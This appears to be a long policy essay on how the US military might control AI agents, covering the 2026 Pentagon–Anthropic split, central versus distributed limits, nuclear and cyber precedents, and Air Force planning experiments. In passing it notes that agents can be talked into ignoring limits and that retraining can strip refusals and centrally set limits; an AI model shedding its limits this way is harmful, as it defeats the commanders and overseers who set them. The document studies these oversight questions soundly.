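The Pentagon did not do well on this test in 2026. In March it allowed 180 days to remove Claude, and Freedom Bunker cites a CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after talks had collapsed. Harris and Cho write in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that eight other technology companies had agreements covering classified systems by 1 May, but Vincent (2026) found in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon was still completing the move in mid-September. The Pentagon evidently signed up alternative suppliers more quickly than it moved the work to them.

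Some of that delay is unavoidable. If a headquarters has 40 agents and wants each to work with any of three models, it has 120 combinations to test. At two days each, testing takes 240 days, and it has to begin again when a supplier releases a new model. The headquarters could reduce this work by keeping a tested substitute only for the few agents that a mission cannot do without, and accepting an interruption in the rest.

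State-controlled software also cannot make a model do something its supplier trained it to refuse. It can block an output or send the question to a different model, but if every available model refuses, the state has no answer to approve. To control the constraints fully, the military would need models that it trains or can retrain itself. If one contractor builds and maintains the software that connects the models, the Pentagon will depend on that contractor instead of on a model supplier.

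Wei and Shu want a rule that no AI output can directly trigger an attack or another consequential action. This would protect human authority well, but it would prohibit the Patriot air-defense system's automatic mode. Their argument is conceptual, with no experiment to support it, and they keep the workings of their framework as a trade secret. The principle is still useful because it would have let the Pentagon treat Anthropic's refusal as an ordinary commercial disagreement, since a buyer with a tested substitute does not need to threaten its supplier.

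### Where the contract stops

A contract governs what a supplier delivers, but a commander can use the product in ways that neither side discussed. The Pentagon could require a targeting tool to display the date of its newest image of every site, and testers could confirm that it does. But the contract can't ensure that a major with 300 targets to check before midnight looks at the date. That depends on the major and on the general who set the deadline.

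Anthropic tried to govern use by contract when it set its two limits. The company could not see what the military asked Claude to do, so it might never have found out if an officer had used Claude to run an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon's contracting officers also have difficulty checking whether their own clauses are followed. They can inspect a product when it arrives, but they rarely visit the headquarters that uses it and have no power to give orders there.

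Moving purchasing closer to front-line units would help the people who write requirements understand how units will use an agent, but the requirements still would not bind the units' commanders. If a contract calls for an agent that requests approval before it reroutes a convoy, the supplier meets that requirement by delivering an agent that does so. A colonel can still tell the staff to approve every request without reading it, and only someone with authority over the colonel can forbid that.

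## Central and distributed control

Under central control, one body sets and changes the limits on AI agents for the whole force, while under distributed control many commands do this for themselves. For example, a single office could forbid staff throughout the force from approving an agent's requests without reading them, or each headquarters could decide whether to allow this. Few forces would choose either in pure form, because controlling an agent involves several jobs that a force can assign separately.

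### Four jobs to assign

| Job | One body does it for the whole force | Each command does it for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits | One office bans strikes near hospitals everywhere | Each command draws its own no-strike zones |
| Granting freedom to act | The Secretary approves each mission on which agents may act alone | A brigade commander switches an agent on |
| Withdrawing that freedom | A headquarters can stop every copy of an agent | Each unit can stop its own agents |
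| Keeping records | All logs go to one archive | Each unit stores its own logs |

Each of the four jobs can be central or distributed, so there are 16 possible arrangements. A railway uses a mixed arrangement, in which the company sets speed limits for the whole line, any passenger can pull the emergency cord, and a recorder stores the result for investigators.

The power to withdraw an agent's freedom to act is the easiest to share, since a headquarters and a unit can each have a stop button. It still needs care, because an enemy would want to trigger a button that stops every air-defence agent at once. Records are the best thing to centralise, since the analyst's note about the Minab school never reached the main targeting database.

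### The case for central control

Uniform limits matter most where units operate next to each other. Suppose one brigade lets its drones attack any vehicle that crosses a river after dark, while the neighboring brigade sends ambulances back across the same river. Each practice may be reasonable on its own, but together they would lead to drones killing medics. A body with authority over both brigades might notice the conflict.

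However, the same limits don't suit commands that operate under different conditions. The National Academies' *Advanced Battle Management System* (2022), a review of an Air Force project to connect its forces, quotes an Army general who objected to every service adopting the Air Force's system, because other services might plan for hundreds where the Army plans for thousands. A frigate might never reach a cap of ten agent actions an hour, but the same cap could paralyse a division. One compromise is for a central authority to set the rules that protect neighbours and civilians, and for commands to choose the rest.

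Expertise in testing agents is also scarce. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and identifies eight assumptions behind them, all of which are less reliable for agents. For example, testers normally assume that units will use the same system they examined, but an agent that remembers its earlier work changes from week to week without any update. Twenty commands would struggle to find 20 teams able to handle such problems, given that the Pentagon has had trouble staffing even one small office for responsible AI.

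The same finding limits what a central team can promise. After a month in 20 headquarters, one approved agent has become 20 slightly different agents, and the central team has tested none of them. Richard and colleagues recommend monitoring agents in service. For whatever testers cannot establish, they recommend approvals that expire and have a named owner. The experts could therefore write the tests centrally, and each command could run them on its own copy.

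Central control also helps voters and legislators. If one office sets the limits, Congress knows whom to question, and a new president can change the policy everywhere. This works only if Congress can read the policy and the office has time to consider what it signs. A staff of 15 with thousands of requests for exceptions will be accountable for decisions it has barely reviewed.

### The case for distributed control

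A brigade commander who discovers that the enemy is using a new kind of decoy can tighten an agent's rules within minutes, while an office in Washington might take days. But central limits don't slow an agent much once they are written. Most of the delay comes from asking a distant headquarters to approve individual actions or change a rule. The need for speed is therefore a good reason to let commanders grant and withdraw an agent's freedom on the spot, but a weaker reason to let them write all of its limits.

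Local commanders know things that no database contains, such as which road fills with families on market day. But they badly want their own mission to succeed, and they may not know what their neighbours need. Their local knowledge is a good reason to let them add restrictions, but letting them remove restrictions that protect other people is riskier.

The National Academies argue that units that lose communications with their joint headquarters need both the understanding and the authority to act on a commander's general intent. They also ask whether lower-level units can be trusted with decisions that could escalate a conflict between nuclear powers. A cut-off unit can still obey central limits if its AI agents carry them in a signed permit, but the permit may be dangerous a few days later if the front line has moved.

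Distributed control also allows experiments. If 20 commands try different settings, they may find a good one that no central planner would have thought of. For this to work, someone has to collect the results and compare them fairly, since a low error rate in the Pacific could simply reflect a lack of activity there. Without a shared record, each command may repeat mistakes that others have already made.

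### Many small errors or one large one

A simple sum helps to separate these arguments. Suppose 20 commands each have a 2 per cent chance per year of giving their agents a wrong permission. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one command errs is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

If all 20 commands share one central setting with the same 2 per cent chance of being wrong, either all of them err or none does.

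| | 20 independent settings | One shared setting |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of commands in error | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance that at least one errs | 33% | 2% |
| Chance that all err | Practically zero | 2% |

Shared and independent settings produce the same expected number of errors, so the choice depends on which pattern of failure is worse. If an error only sends fuel to the wrong depots, the losses add up and neither arrangement is better on average. If a single error could start a war, for example by letting an agent fire on a nuclear power's ship, independent settings are about 17 times as dangerous. But if the danger is that every air-defence agent stops firing on the same night, the shared setting is far worse.

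In practice, the commands' errors would not be independent. The commands might buy the same model and copy the same instructions. Suppose each of the 20 commands has a 1 per cent chance of making its own error, and something they all share has a 1 per cent chance of being faulty. The chance of at least one error is then 19 per cent, and the chance that all 20 are wrong is about 1 per cent. Such a force carries some risk of both isolated errors and a failure across every command at once, even though its control is distributed on paper.

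On 24 July 2025 a software fault took Starlink, the satellite internet service, offline for about two and a half hours. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces reported that it was down along the entire front. Many Ukrainian units choose their own tactics and equipment, but they depended on Starlink for their connection, so they lost it at the same time.

The calculation also assumes that a central body is as error-prone as a command. Better experts might cut its risk from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, which would halve the expected number of errors to 0.2. But an enemy has much more reason to attack a setting that governs 20 commands than one that governs a single command.

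A central body can reduce the risk of a shared failure by trying each change on two commands first. If the trial reveals three-quarters of wrong settings, the chance that all 20 commands receive a wrong one falls from 2 to 0.5 per cent. But the other 18 commands have to wait for the change, which is hard to accept if it fixes a fault that the enemy is already exploiting.

### Nuclear weapons

Governments have faced this trade-off with nuclear weapons since the 1950s. The political scientist Peter Feaver named it the always/never dilemma. As War on the Rocks explains, the weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it and never launch without such an order. Even one unauthorised launch is too many. But if an enemy destroys the capital and no survivor has the authority to order retaliation, the whole force fails at once.

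President Eisenhower prepared for the possible loss of the capital by delegating authority in advance. In the mid-1950s he first delegated authority to use nuclear weapons for the air defence of American territory, according to the National Security Archive (2001), a research institute that obtained the declassified instructions. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) shows that in late 1959 he approved instructions that let top commanders respond quickly to other attacks. The most likely case was a nuclear strike on the United States after which "immediate communications have become impossible" between the president and Pentagon officials, in the words of the instructions quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*.

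Eisenhower's government assigned the four jobs separately. *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)*, from The President and the Bomb, summarises a 1957 draft that limited commanders to the size and number of weapons necessary and required them to report any use to the president at once. The instructions for the Atlantic commander, in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, also required him to warn crewed retaliatory forces that they might be recalled before they reached their targets. So the president set the limits and received the report, a distant commander could decide to act, and someone could still recall the bombers. An AI agent can be recalled like a bomber until an enemy jams its radio link, after which it is as impossible to recall as a ballistic missile.

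The weak point was the condition that triggered the delegation. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command in the Pacific as a RAND Corporation analyst, later wrote that radio contact between Washington and Admiral Harry Felt's headquarters in Hawaii failed for part of nearly every day. Felt had passed similar authority to commanders below him, whose links to Hawaii also failed regularly. Atmospheric disturbances could therefore partly meet a condition that was supposed to indicate a catastrophe. A force that gives its agents more freedom when they lose contact faces the same problem, and its enemy can also cut contact on purpose.

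McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, warned him in January 1961 that a commander who could not reach the president might start a nuclear war in response to a large Soviet military action. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks, known as permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in NATO countries. A crew cannot arm a locked weapon without a code held by a higher authority. The documents reported by the Los Angeles Times suggest that Kennedy nevertheless kept Eisenhower's instructions in place.

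Kennedy's two policies are compatible because a commander can be given authority in advance to fire a weapon that is locked until he receives a code. A government that uses both policies can choose, for each weapon, whether to risk that an authorized commander can't fire it or that a crew can fire it without authorization. The United States locked bombs stored at bases abroad, where a rogue officer or an ally's troops might seize them. For decades the Navy's missile submarines had no locks, because a code might never reach a submarine after an attack.

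Locks also work only if the people who use them don't bypass them. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that Strategic Air Command kept the codes on its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros for years so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force later denied ever using such a code. Whoever is right, central enforcement of an agent's limits could fail in the same way if a headquarters requires a digital signature for every strike and a busy unit leaves the signing key logged in all day.

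### Cyber operations

American cyber operations are in some ways a closer precedent for AI agents, because malicious code acts quickly and can spread beyond its target. The United States has tried both a tight approval process and a looser one for these operations.

President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20 in October 2012, and Edward Snowden leaked it the next year. The directive required the president's specific approval for any cyber operation that was reasonably likely to have "significant consequences", such as loss of life, serious damage to property or serious harm to foreign policy. Officials from several departments reviewed proposals in committees of the National Security Council. The Secretary of Defense could act against an imminent or ongoing attack without prior approval if there was no time to get it.

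The 2012 process resembles the proposal that a person should approve only an agent's serious decisions. Both have the weakness that someone must judge in advance whether the consequences will be significant, and the directive gave that judgment to the head of the department that wanted to act. The process also gave other departments a chance to object. Before Cyber Command attacked the Islamic State's online propaganda network in 2016, officials argued over whether to warn the friendly countries that hosted some of the servers. This took time, but a soldier carrying out the attack would have been a poor judge of how Germany might react.

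President Trump replaced the directive in August 2018 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, which is classified. The Pentagon's general counsel, Paul Ney, said in a 2020 speech that it allows the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the Secretary of Defense for time-sensitive cyber operations. Also in August 2018, Congress passed a law that treats secret military cyber operations as a traditional military activity, which made it easier to conduct them without the procedures for covert action.

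Cyber Command became more active. On the day of the November 2018 midterm elections, it cut off internet access for the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that had spread propaganda to American voters, The Washington Post reported a few months later. A Russian outlet linked to the agency admitted some damage to its equipment but called the attack a failure. General Paul Nakasone, who then led Cyber Command, told senators in March 2021 that it had carried out more than two dozen operations to counter foreign threats to the 2020 election.

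These numbers measure only activity, so they don't show whether the looser process was better. There is no public count of operations that failed, hit the wrong network or provoked retaliation under either policy. No known operation under the 2018 memorandum caused a disaster, which is mildly reassuring, but the government would probably have kept a near miss secret. In 2022 the Biden administration reviewed the memorandum and reportedly left most of the Pentagon's delegated authority in place, so officials from both parties seem to have found the results acceptable.

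The change also distributed control less than it might seem. Authority moved one level down, from the president to the Secretary, who could pass it to a single specialised command, Cyber Command. That command has its own lawyers and can compare one operation with the next, which 20 regional headquarters could not easily do. Lawmakers could see less of the policy than before, because the White House did not let members of Congress read the memorandum until 2020, after they had pressed for it in legislation. A policy that delegates more authority should probably give the people who oversee it more access to its rules and results.

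### Delta and the Pentagon's joint network

Control over agents also depends on who builds the software that connects them. Ukraine's Delta, a battlefield management system, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew to show soldiers in the Donbas region what was in front of them. According to CSIS, it grew one application at a time as units asked for features such as drone collision prevention, friend-or-foe identification, and live video with AI analysis. It now combines data from drones, commercial satellites, acoustic sensors, and civilians, who report sightings through a chatbot. Its developers connected it to NATO's older systems only after it worked with the newer ones.

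Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) is the Pentagon's plan to link the sensors and weapons of every US military service and of allies. It is officially "a concept, architecture, and approach" rather than a product that soldiers can install. The National Academies found in 2022 that each service, combatant command and defence agency was developing its own system with little coordination. The team in charge had too many participants and too little power, so the Academies recommended a joint body that could make binding technical, operational and command decisions.

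Four years later, CSIS described similar fragmentation. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven a programme of record, which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's plans and budget, and effectively made it the core of CJADC2. The services still run their own projects on top of Maven or alongside it. The Army alone has a Maven contract and a separate command-and-control programme, with one industry team led by Lockheed Martin and another by Anduril. In May it held an event at Fort Carson where companies tried to make their systems communicate with each other.

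Maven may also be the wrong tool for this role. A backbone for AI agents would need to plan missions, divide up airspace and direct thousands of drones. Maven's designers built it to find targets, and CSIS points out that it gives commanders a shared picture of intelligence but doesn't do any of those three jobs.

Ukraine distributed the choice of features in its Delta software but centralised the connections, so its experience doesn't quite show that distributed control beats central control. Ukrainian soldiers had a great deal of influence over what the software did, and then most of them used the same software. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll praised Delta because it joins every drone, sensor and weapon in "one single network". The United States came close to doing the reverse, because the Pentagon had a single grand concept and then let each service build its own version.

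The comparison is limited because Ukraine has been fighting one enemy on its own territory and, as CSIS notes, could build from scratch, which the Pentagon cannot. CSIS also doesn't measure how many battles Delta helped to win. A common network has a further drawback, since an intruder who gets into it may see or corrupt what every unit sees.

### One shared layer or models that units control

CSIS wants the Pentagon to own a single layer of software that can direct any approved drone, ground robot or sensor, whichever company makes it. An Army drone that spots a target could then cue a closer Navy munition. CSIS argues that a private company should not own a capability this important, just as it should not own nuclear weapons, because a chief executive could change the terms. Companies would still write the software, and units would help shape it by using it in training from the start.

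Nichols, who wants commanders to treat agents as subordinates, is more worried about depending on remote systems. He argues in War on the Rocks that if an agent's model runs in a remote data centre, the unit and the supplier both have control over the agent, although only one can be its commander. An enemy can cut the link or bomb the data centre, and a contract dispute can end access to the model before the fighting starts, as Anthropic's dispute did for many users this year. Even a military-run data centre is no use to a unit that can't connect to it. Nichols therefore wants units to have models on their own equipment, with access to the weights, so that they can examine the models and retrain them for particular missions.

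Small models make this more practical than it used to be. Nichols runs a Chinese model, Qwen3.6, on consumer graphics cards and old gaming laptops, and reports that a team won a leading reasoning competition in 2026 with a 27-billion-parameter version. A vehicle could carry the hardware to run a model of that size. However, a home project that searches for cheap computer parts is weak evidence about combat, and Nichols's preference for local control doesn't require every unit to train its own version.

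The two proposals conflict most over retraining. If 20 commands each retrain a model and a team of experts needs four weeks to test each version, testing them all would take the team 80 weeks, and by then most of the versions will have changed again. Retraining could also remove a limit set centrally, just as it can remove a model's refusals.

The CSIS and Nichols proposals mostly deal with different parts of the system. CSIS's layer would decide which drone goes where, and Nichols's models would handle a unit's reasoning when it is alone. A force could use both if the shared layer issued signed limits, the local agent stored them, and a layer that the unit can't edit enforced them. Headquarters could then reassign the unit's drones while the link worked, and the local agent would continue within the last limits it received if the link failed. Units could choose among a few tested models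 and give them local data, but retraining the weights would require a new test.

Air Force researchers tested a small version of the shared layer in a summer 2026 experiment. They used an "orchestrator", government-owned software that lets competing companies' tools run side by side. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* quotes a project manager who said that the Air Force was "no longer locked into a single vendor's closed architecture". That is promising for buyers, but the experiment lasted two weeks, ran on an unclassified network, and didn't include jamming or conflicting requests from generals for the same aircraft.

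In an earlier experiment in May, Colonel John Ohlund, who runs the Air Force's programme, distinguished between preparing an action and authorising it. He says in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) that an air battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber attack but can prepare the options for the commander who does. A shared layer could let agents plan with every service's weapons while each commander keeps the authority to release their own.

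### Experiments with AI-assisted staffs

If AI lets a small staff do the work of a large one, distributed control becomes easier, because expertise no longer has to be in a few big headquarters. The Air Force has tested this in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH).

In July 2025, six company teams and one military team built tools to choose the best available weapon for a target, then compared crews who used the tools with crews who worked without AI. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the tools took less than ten seconds, gave 30 times as many options as people did, and were about as accurate. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At a minute per solution, an officer would need more than 100 hours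 to read one company's output. Breaking Defense (2025) also reported that some of the AI plans wouldn't have worked.

A later experiment, in September 2025, tested the planning of whole courses of action, such as how to protect a disabled Navy ship or move aircraft from a damaged base. American, Canadian and British personnel took part. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes to produce a plan, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The best AI tools were up to 90 per cent faster, and 97 per cent of their plans met the same standard.

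These figures compare the best machine results with typical human ones, and the conditions favoured the machines. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports that the organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems under stress, after a briefing of about 20 pages. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the 97 per cent tool had cleaned and translated all the briefing data beforehand, and human operators had to simulate the weather by hand. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

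Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's planning model. If software did all 13, and each step independently had a 97 per cent chance of being right, the whole plan would be right about 67 per cent of the time. By the May 2026 experiment, the teams had linked tools for three of the steps. One captain told Henley that his team could do five or six tasks in the time one used to take, but the Air Force's account includes no error rates.

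The results are still encouraging for small staffs, because a junior crew with a good tool may be able to produce decent plans for weapons it has never used. This weakens the argument that expertise must be centralized, but the crew may not be able to tell the good plans from the bad ones.

*Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a CSIS study by Jensen and Strohmeyer, compares three replacements for the traditional staff, which has separate sections for intelligence, logistics and other functions. In the Networked Staff, each section keeps a few people and gets its own agent. In the Relational Staff, groups of agents produce competing plans and a human "switcher" chooses between them. In the Adaptive Staff, people and agents revise plans in continuous loops. Jensen and Strohmeyer asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to score how each design would cope with three Chinese campaigns,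 and officers discussed the models' answers in three workshops of about ten officers each.

| Campaign | Networked | Relational | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 3.37 | 3.60 | 4.07 |
| Missile and air strikes | 4.10 | 3.50 | 4.40 |
| Landing | 3.30 | 4.60 | 4.23 |
| Reported overall average | 3.59 | 3.90 | 4.39 |

Jensen and Strohmeyer conclude that the Adaptive Staff scored highest across all scenarios, but their own appendix puts the Relational Staff first in the landing. The averages also seem to contain an error. If each campaign counts equally, the Adaptive Staff's overall score should be 4.23, not 4.39, though it would still come first.

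A bigger problem is that all the scores are opinions of three language models about staffs that exist only on paper. Each design received 90 scores, and the differences between designs are statistically significant, but asking the same models repeatedly shows how consistent their opinions are, not whether they are right. The study also didn't score the traditional staff, so it can't establish that any of the three designs would be an improvement. Jensen and Strohmeyer call the results "only illustrative" and recommend years of experiments. The Pentagon's AI office funded the study, and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, whose software the study used.

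Real officers have done less well with AI than one might expect from the scores. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025. One team used Scale AI's Donovan, running the model GPT-4o, which proposed a plan that ignored limits on resources. The team adopted the plan and realised half an hour later that it couldn't work. Even then, one player objected, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

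In another exercise that month, students wrote a policy response to a Chinese cyber-attack without considering Taiwan, and Donovan didn't mention it either. Wilcox and Metcalf infer that generative AI can't reason about unprecedented situations. Two exercises, which they call anecdotal, are far too little evidence for that, especially since the 2024 model used was far weaker than current ones. The first game is more useful because it shows how a team can stick with a machine's first suggestion after seeing the flaw in it.

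Under distributed control, 20 commanders may decide separately and still all make the same mistake if their headquarters use the same planning agent and each starts from the agent's first suggestion. Their errors would be more independent if some headquarters used a different model, or if every staff sketched its own plan before seeing the agent's.

Scale AI, which sells AI agents, has urged the Pentagon to compare staffs with and without them in every major wargame that uses AI. That would be a good start, but none of these experiments has tested who should control the agents. Organizers could test this by giving half the teams limits set by a central office, letting the rest write their own, and cutting everyone's communications halfway through. The umpires should count each team's strikes on the wrong targets and missed chances to defend, as well as the plans it produced.

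## Offices that answer to two chains of authority

A force could give responsibility for the limits on its AI agents to an office with two superiors, rather than to one distant office or 20 separate commands. Such an office is dual-homed if one superior belongs to a technical or purchasing chain and the other to an operational chain. For example, a team of engineers at a headquarters in Hawaii would be dual-homed if the admiral there directed its daily work and a chief engineer in Washington could overrule it on safety. A liaison office is not dual-homed, because it passes messages between two chains but takes orders from only one.

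### The argument for two superiors

The argument for such an office is that code, doctrine and contracts each fail alone. Code enforces whatever permissions someone loads into it, doctrine cannot stop a program, and a contract binds the supplier but not the officer who uses the product. One body should therefore oversee all three. Because its decisions would affect both how engineers build an agent and how units fight with it, it should answer to both technical authorities and commanders.

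Each of the three fails on its own when the stakes are high, but one is enough for the routine work that many agents do. If a supply agent may send at most 1,000 litres of fuel, a line of code can enforce that limit for years, as long as someone guards the setting. A special office that had to consider every such limit would have no time for the serious ones.

Coordinating doctrine, software and contracting also doesn't obviously require a single body. Suppose a general forbids agents to attack vehicles near a river crossing. Doctrine writers have to tell the staffs, programmers have to change a permission, and a contracting officer may have to get the supplier to retrain a model. If each has a 90 per cent chance of finishing within a week, and their delays are independent, the chance that all three finish within the week is about 73 per cent. Either a single body or a clerk with a checklist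 could follow up on late work.

A better reason for a standing body is that agents keep changing after they are approved. The senior officials who approve an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09 then return to their other work, but someone still has to notice if an update months later changes how the weapon behaves.

It is harder to judge whether this body needs two superiors. An essay in War on the Rocks discusses who gets to define "trustworthy" AI at the Pentagon. Engineers and programme managers would probably stress security against tampering, troops would ask whether they are willing to use the system in battle, and policy officials and lawyers would want human control and decisions they can explain. An office with one superior will tend to adopt that superior's definition, and adding a second would at least make it listen to both.

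But an officer with two superiors can play them off against each other, each superior may assume that the other is watching, and nothing happens while they disagree. Congress passed the Goldwater-Nichols Act partly to end this kind of confusion. The United States has still run several such arrangements for decades, with mixed results.

### Naval Reactors

The best-known example is Naval Reactors, which is responsible for the nuclear reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers. From 1949 Hyman Rickover ran the work from two posts, one in the Navy and one in the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that controlled nuclear technology. He could ask for something as a naval officer and approve it as a Commission official. Richard Hewlett and Francis Duncan describe this arrangement in *Nuclear Navy* (1974), an official history.

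When Rickover retired in 1982, President Reagan set out the arrangement in Executive Order 12344, and Congress later kept it in force by law. The same director heads two units, one in the Navy and one in the Energy Department, which inherited the Commission's reactor work. The director must have a technical background in naval nuclear propulsion and serves an eight-year term. The two departments' secretaries can end the term early only if both agree, so an admiral who finds the director too strict cannot have the director replaced through the Navy alone.

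The director is responsible for a reactor from design to disposal, including safety and training, and has a say in who may operate it, but doesn't command submarines. A captain decides where to sail and whether to attack, but must stay within reactor limits that the captain did not set and cannot change.

Such limits can hurt the people who work under them. The submarine USS Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people on board. The Navy's inquiry concluded that a leak had probably damaged the electrical system and shut down the reactor, leaving the crew without enough power to reach the surface. A rule written to protect the reactor may have made it harder for the crew to save the ship. Naval Reactors later changed its procedures so that crews could restart a reactor faster and use more of its remaining heat.

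The Navy says that its ships have since travelled more than 170 million miles in total without a reactor accident. An office for AI agents would have a harder job, because a supplier may change an agent every two weeks, while a reactor design can stay in service for decades. An enemy may also be able to talk an agent into ignoring its limits, which is not a risk with reactors.

### Special Operations Command and the shared head of Cyber Command

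Congress ordered the creation of Special Operations Command in 1986, partly because the services had neglected special operations forces. Under section 167 of the law on the armed forces, the command has its own budget category, can buy equipment that only those forces need, and trains the people who will use it. But the regional commander runs any special operations mission in the region unless the President or the Secretary of Defense directs otherwise.

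A 2016 law gave US Special Operations Command two chains of authority at the top. The Secretary of Defense gives it operational orders directly, while an assistant secretary sits between the Secretary and the command on organising, training and equipping its forces. This works fairly well because most questions clearly belong to one chain. For example, the operational chain handles a decision to raid a compound, and the other chain handles the purchase of a helicopter. Limits on an AI agent are harder to assign to one chain, because whether a drone may attack without approval concerns both its design and the operation.

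A command that buys its own equipment may also scrutinize its own requirements too little. The Government Accountability Office found in 2023 that Special Operations Command had settled on a fleet of 75 light attack aircraft before doing the analysis to justify the number.

Cyber Command and the National Security Agency have shared a chief since 2010. The command attacks and defends networks, and the agency gathers intelligence from them. The two jobs conflict when an attack would destroy a source of intelligence. In 2008, before the shared post existed, American military specialists took down a web forum that the CIA and the Saudi government had set up to catch extremists. The Washington Post reported in 2010 that the specialists acted over the CIA's objections and accidentally disrupted more than 300 servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas.

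A shared chief can weigh such a conflict quickly because one person considers both sides. But the chief commands only the two organisations, so the CIA would still have had to take its objection elsewhere. Another risk is that one person may settle a dispute without leaving a record of the losing argument.

In 2016 Congress barred the Pentagon from separating the two posts until the Secretary and the Chairman certified that doing so would not weaken Cyber Command. But it did not give the officer who holds both posts the protection that the director of Naval Reactors has. President Trump gave no public reason for dismissing General Timothy Haugh in April 2025, 14 months after Haugh took over. An official who may have to tell a president's favourite commander that an AI agent isn't safe needs stronger protection against dismissal.

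### Promotion and safety in one agency

The Atomic Energy Commission is a warning against combining too many duties in one agency. A 1954 law required it both to encourage a civilian nuclear industry and to license the industry's power stations and keep them safe. Critics said it could not do both properly. At hearings that began in 1972, engineers from the Commission's own laboratories testified that they doubted its evidence that emergency cooling systems would work in an accident.

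Congress abolished the Commission in 1974. It gave licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and gave research and development to a separate agency, which later became part of the Energy Department. Naval Reactors moved to the research side and kept both jobs.

Naval Reactors both built reactors and judged their safety, yet it didn't fail as the civilian commission did. Its position differed from the commission's in two ways that probably mattered. It served a single navy whose sailors slept near the reactors, so the organisation that wanted more reactors would also suffer from an accident, whereas accidents in the industry the commission was encouraging would mostly harm other people. The director of Naval Reactors could also expect to be in office long enough to answer for a bad design.

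Combining the jobs in an office for AI agents may be tolerable if the office answers for an agent's mistakes over many years. If its superiors judge it by how many drones it delivers this year, it will be more like the Atomic Energy Commission.

### The unmanned-systems portfolio office

The Pentagon began its 2026 reorganisation with procurement. In the Department of War memo *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), Hegseth put one manager in charge of developing, buying, fielding and maintaining most of the military's smaller drones, robot boats and ground vehicles. He signed the memo on 29 June and released it on 1 July, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Pentagon Consolidates Unmanned Systems Under New Portfolio Manager*. The portfolio also includes defences against drones and the AI software that lets vehicles operate autonomously or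 in swarms. The Pentagon's largest existing programmes remain outside it.

The manager reports to Deputy Secretary Feinberg, and only Feinberg and Hegseth have more authority over purchases of these systems. The office can direct the services to change their budgets for these systems. It also sets technical and safety certification standards, oversees operational testing and decides when a system is ready for mass production. It can halt the fielding of any system, as far as the law allows.

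The office has no authority over how commanders use systems they already have. Hegseth wrote that its power to direct other organisations' staff "does not extend to the operational employment of military forces". The manager can therefore stop a shipment of drones to the Pacific, but can't order the admiral there to ground drones that are already there. The under secretary for policy also remains in charge of policy, but must now coordinate with the office on unmanned systems.

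The office reports only to the deputy secretary, so it does not answer to two chains of authority. An executive board gives it direction, but the members Hegseth named are the deputy secretary, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, two under secretaries and the secretaries of the military departments. Feinberg can add members, but the board Hegseth named includes no combatant commander and no one from the policy office. Hegseth did ask the manager to submit a plan for coordinating with the combatant commands within 90 days of the manager's appointment.

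The office combines jobs that Congress separated in 1974. It writes the safety standards for drones that it also has to get to troops quickly, in a department whose secretary wrote that "speed of execution is paramount". A manager who halts a system for safety reasons will miss a production target and has to report on that target every quarter. The memo leaves some outside checks in place, such as the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, but the Director's office may be about to lose much of its funding.

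On 5 August the Navy set up a similar office for robotic and autonomous systems. The U.S. Navy's *Department of the Navy Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager* (2026) describes the new office as a partner to the Pentagon's.

### Autonomous Warfare Command and Project Agincourt

Hegseth announced a bigger change on 30 September, in a speech at Marine Corps Base Quantico. A four-star officer would lead a new Autonomous Warfare Command, or AutoWarCom, with "service-like authorities" to spread robotic and autonomous systems through the force. He set a target date of 1 October 2027 and said the Pentagon would ask Congress for the necessary legislation (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

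Until then, a team called Project Agincourt is handling the preparations. Its leaders are Owen West, a former Goldman Sachs energy trader who was running the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief. According to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, a second memo, released after the speech, made the portfolio office responsible for the project and put the two men in charge of that office.

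West and Strasiser seem to have two superiors, Feinberg and Hegseth, but the project answers to a single chain of authority because Feinberg is Hegseth's deputy. Under the June memo, the head of the portfolio office reports to Feinberg, while Vincent writes that the pair report directly to Hegseth.

The project is testing what Hegseth calls "warfighting acquisition", in which companies work directly with military units and decisions about money move closer to the front. Army Times reports that realistic exercises and, when possible, combat will show which systems deserve rapid expansion. In a letter of 19 October quoted by MeriTalk, West and Strasiser promised to let each theatre build its own mix of systems, since the Pacific and Europe need different ones. Combatant commanders, who have traditionally had little say over what they get, would gain some of the buyer's influence.

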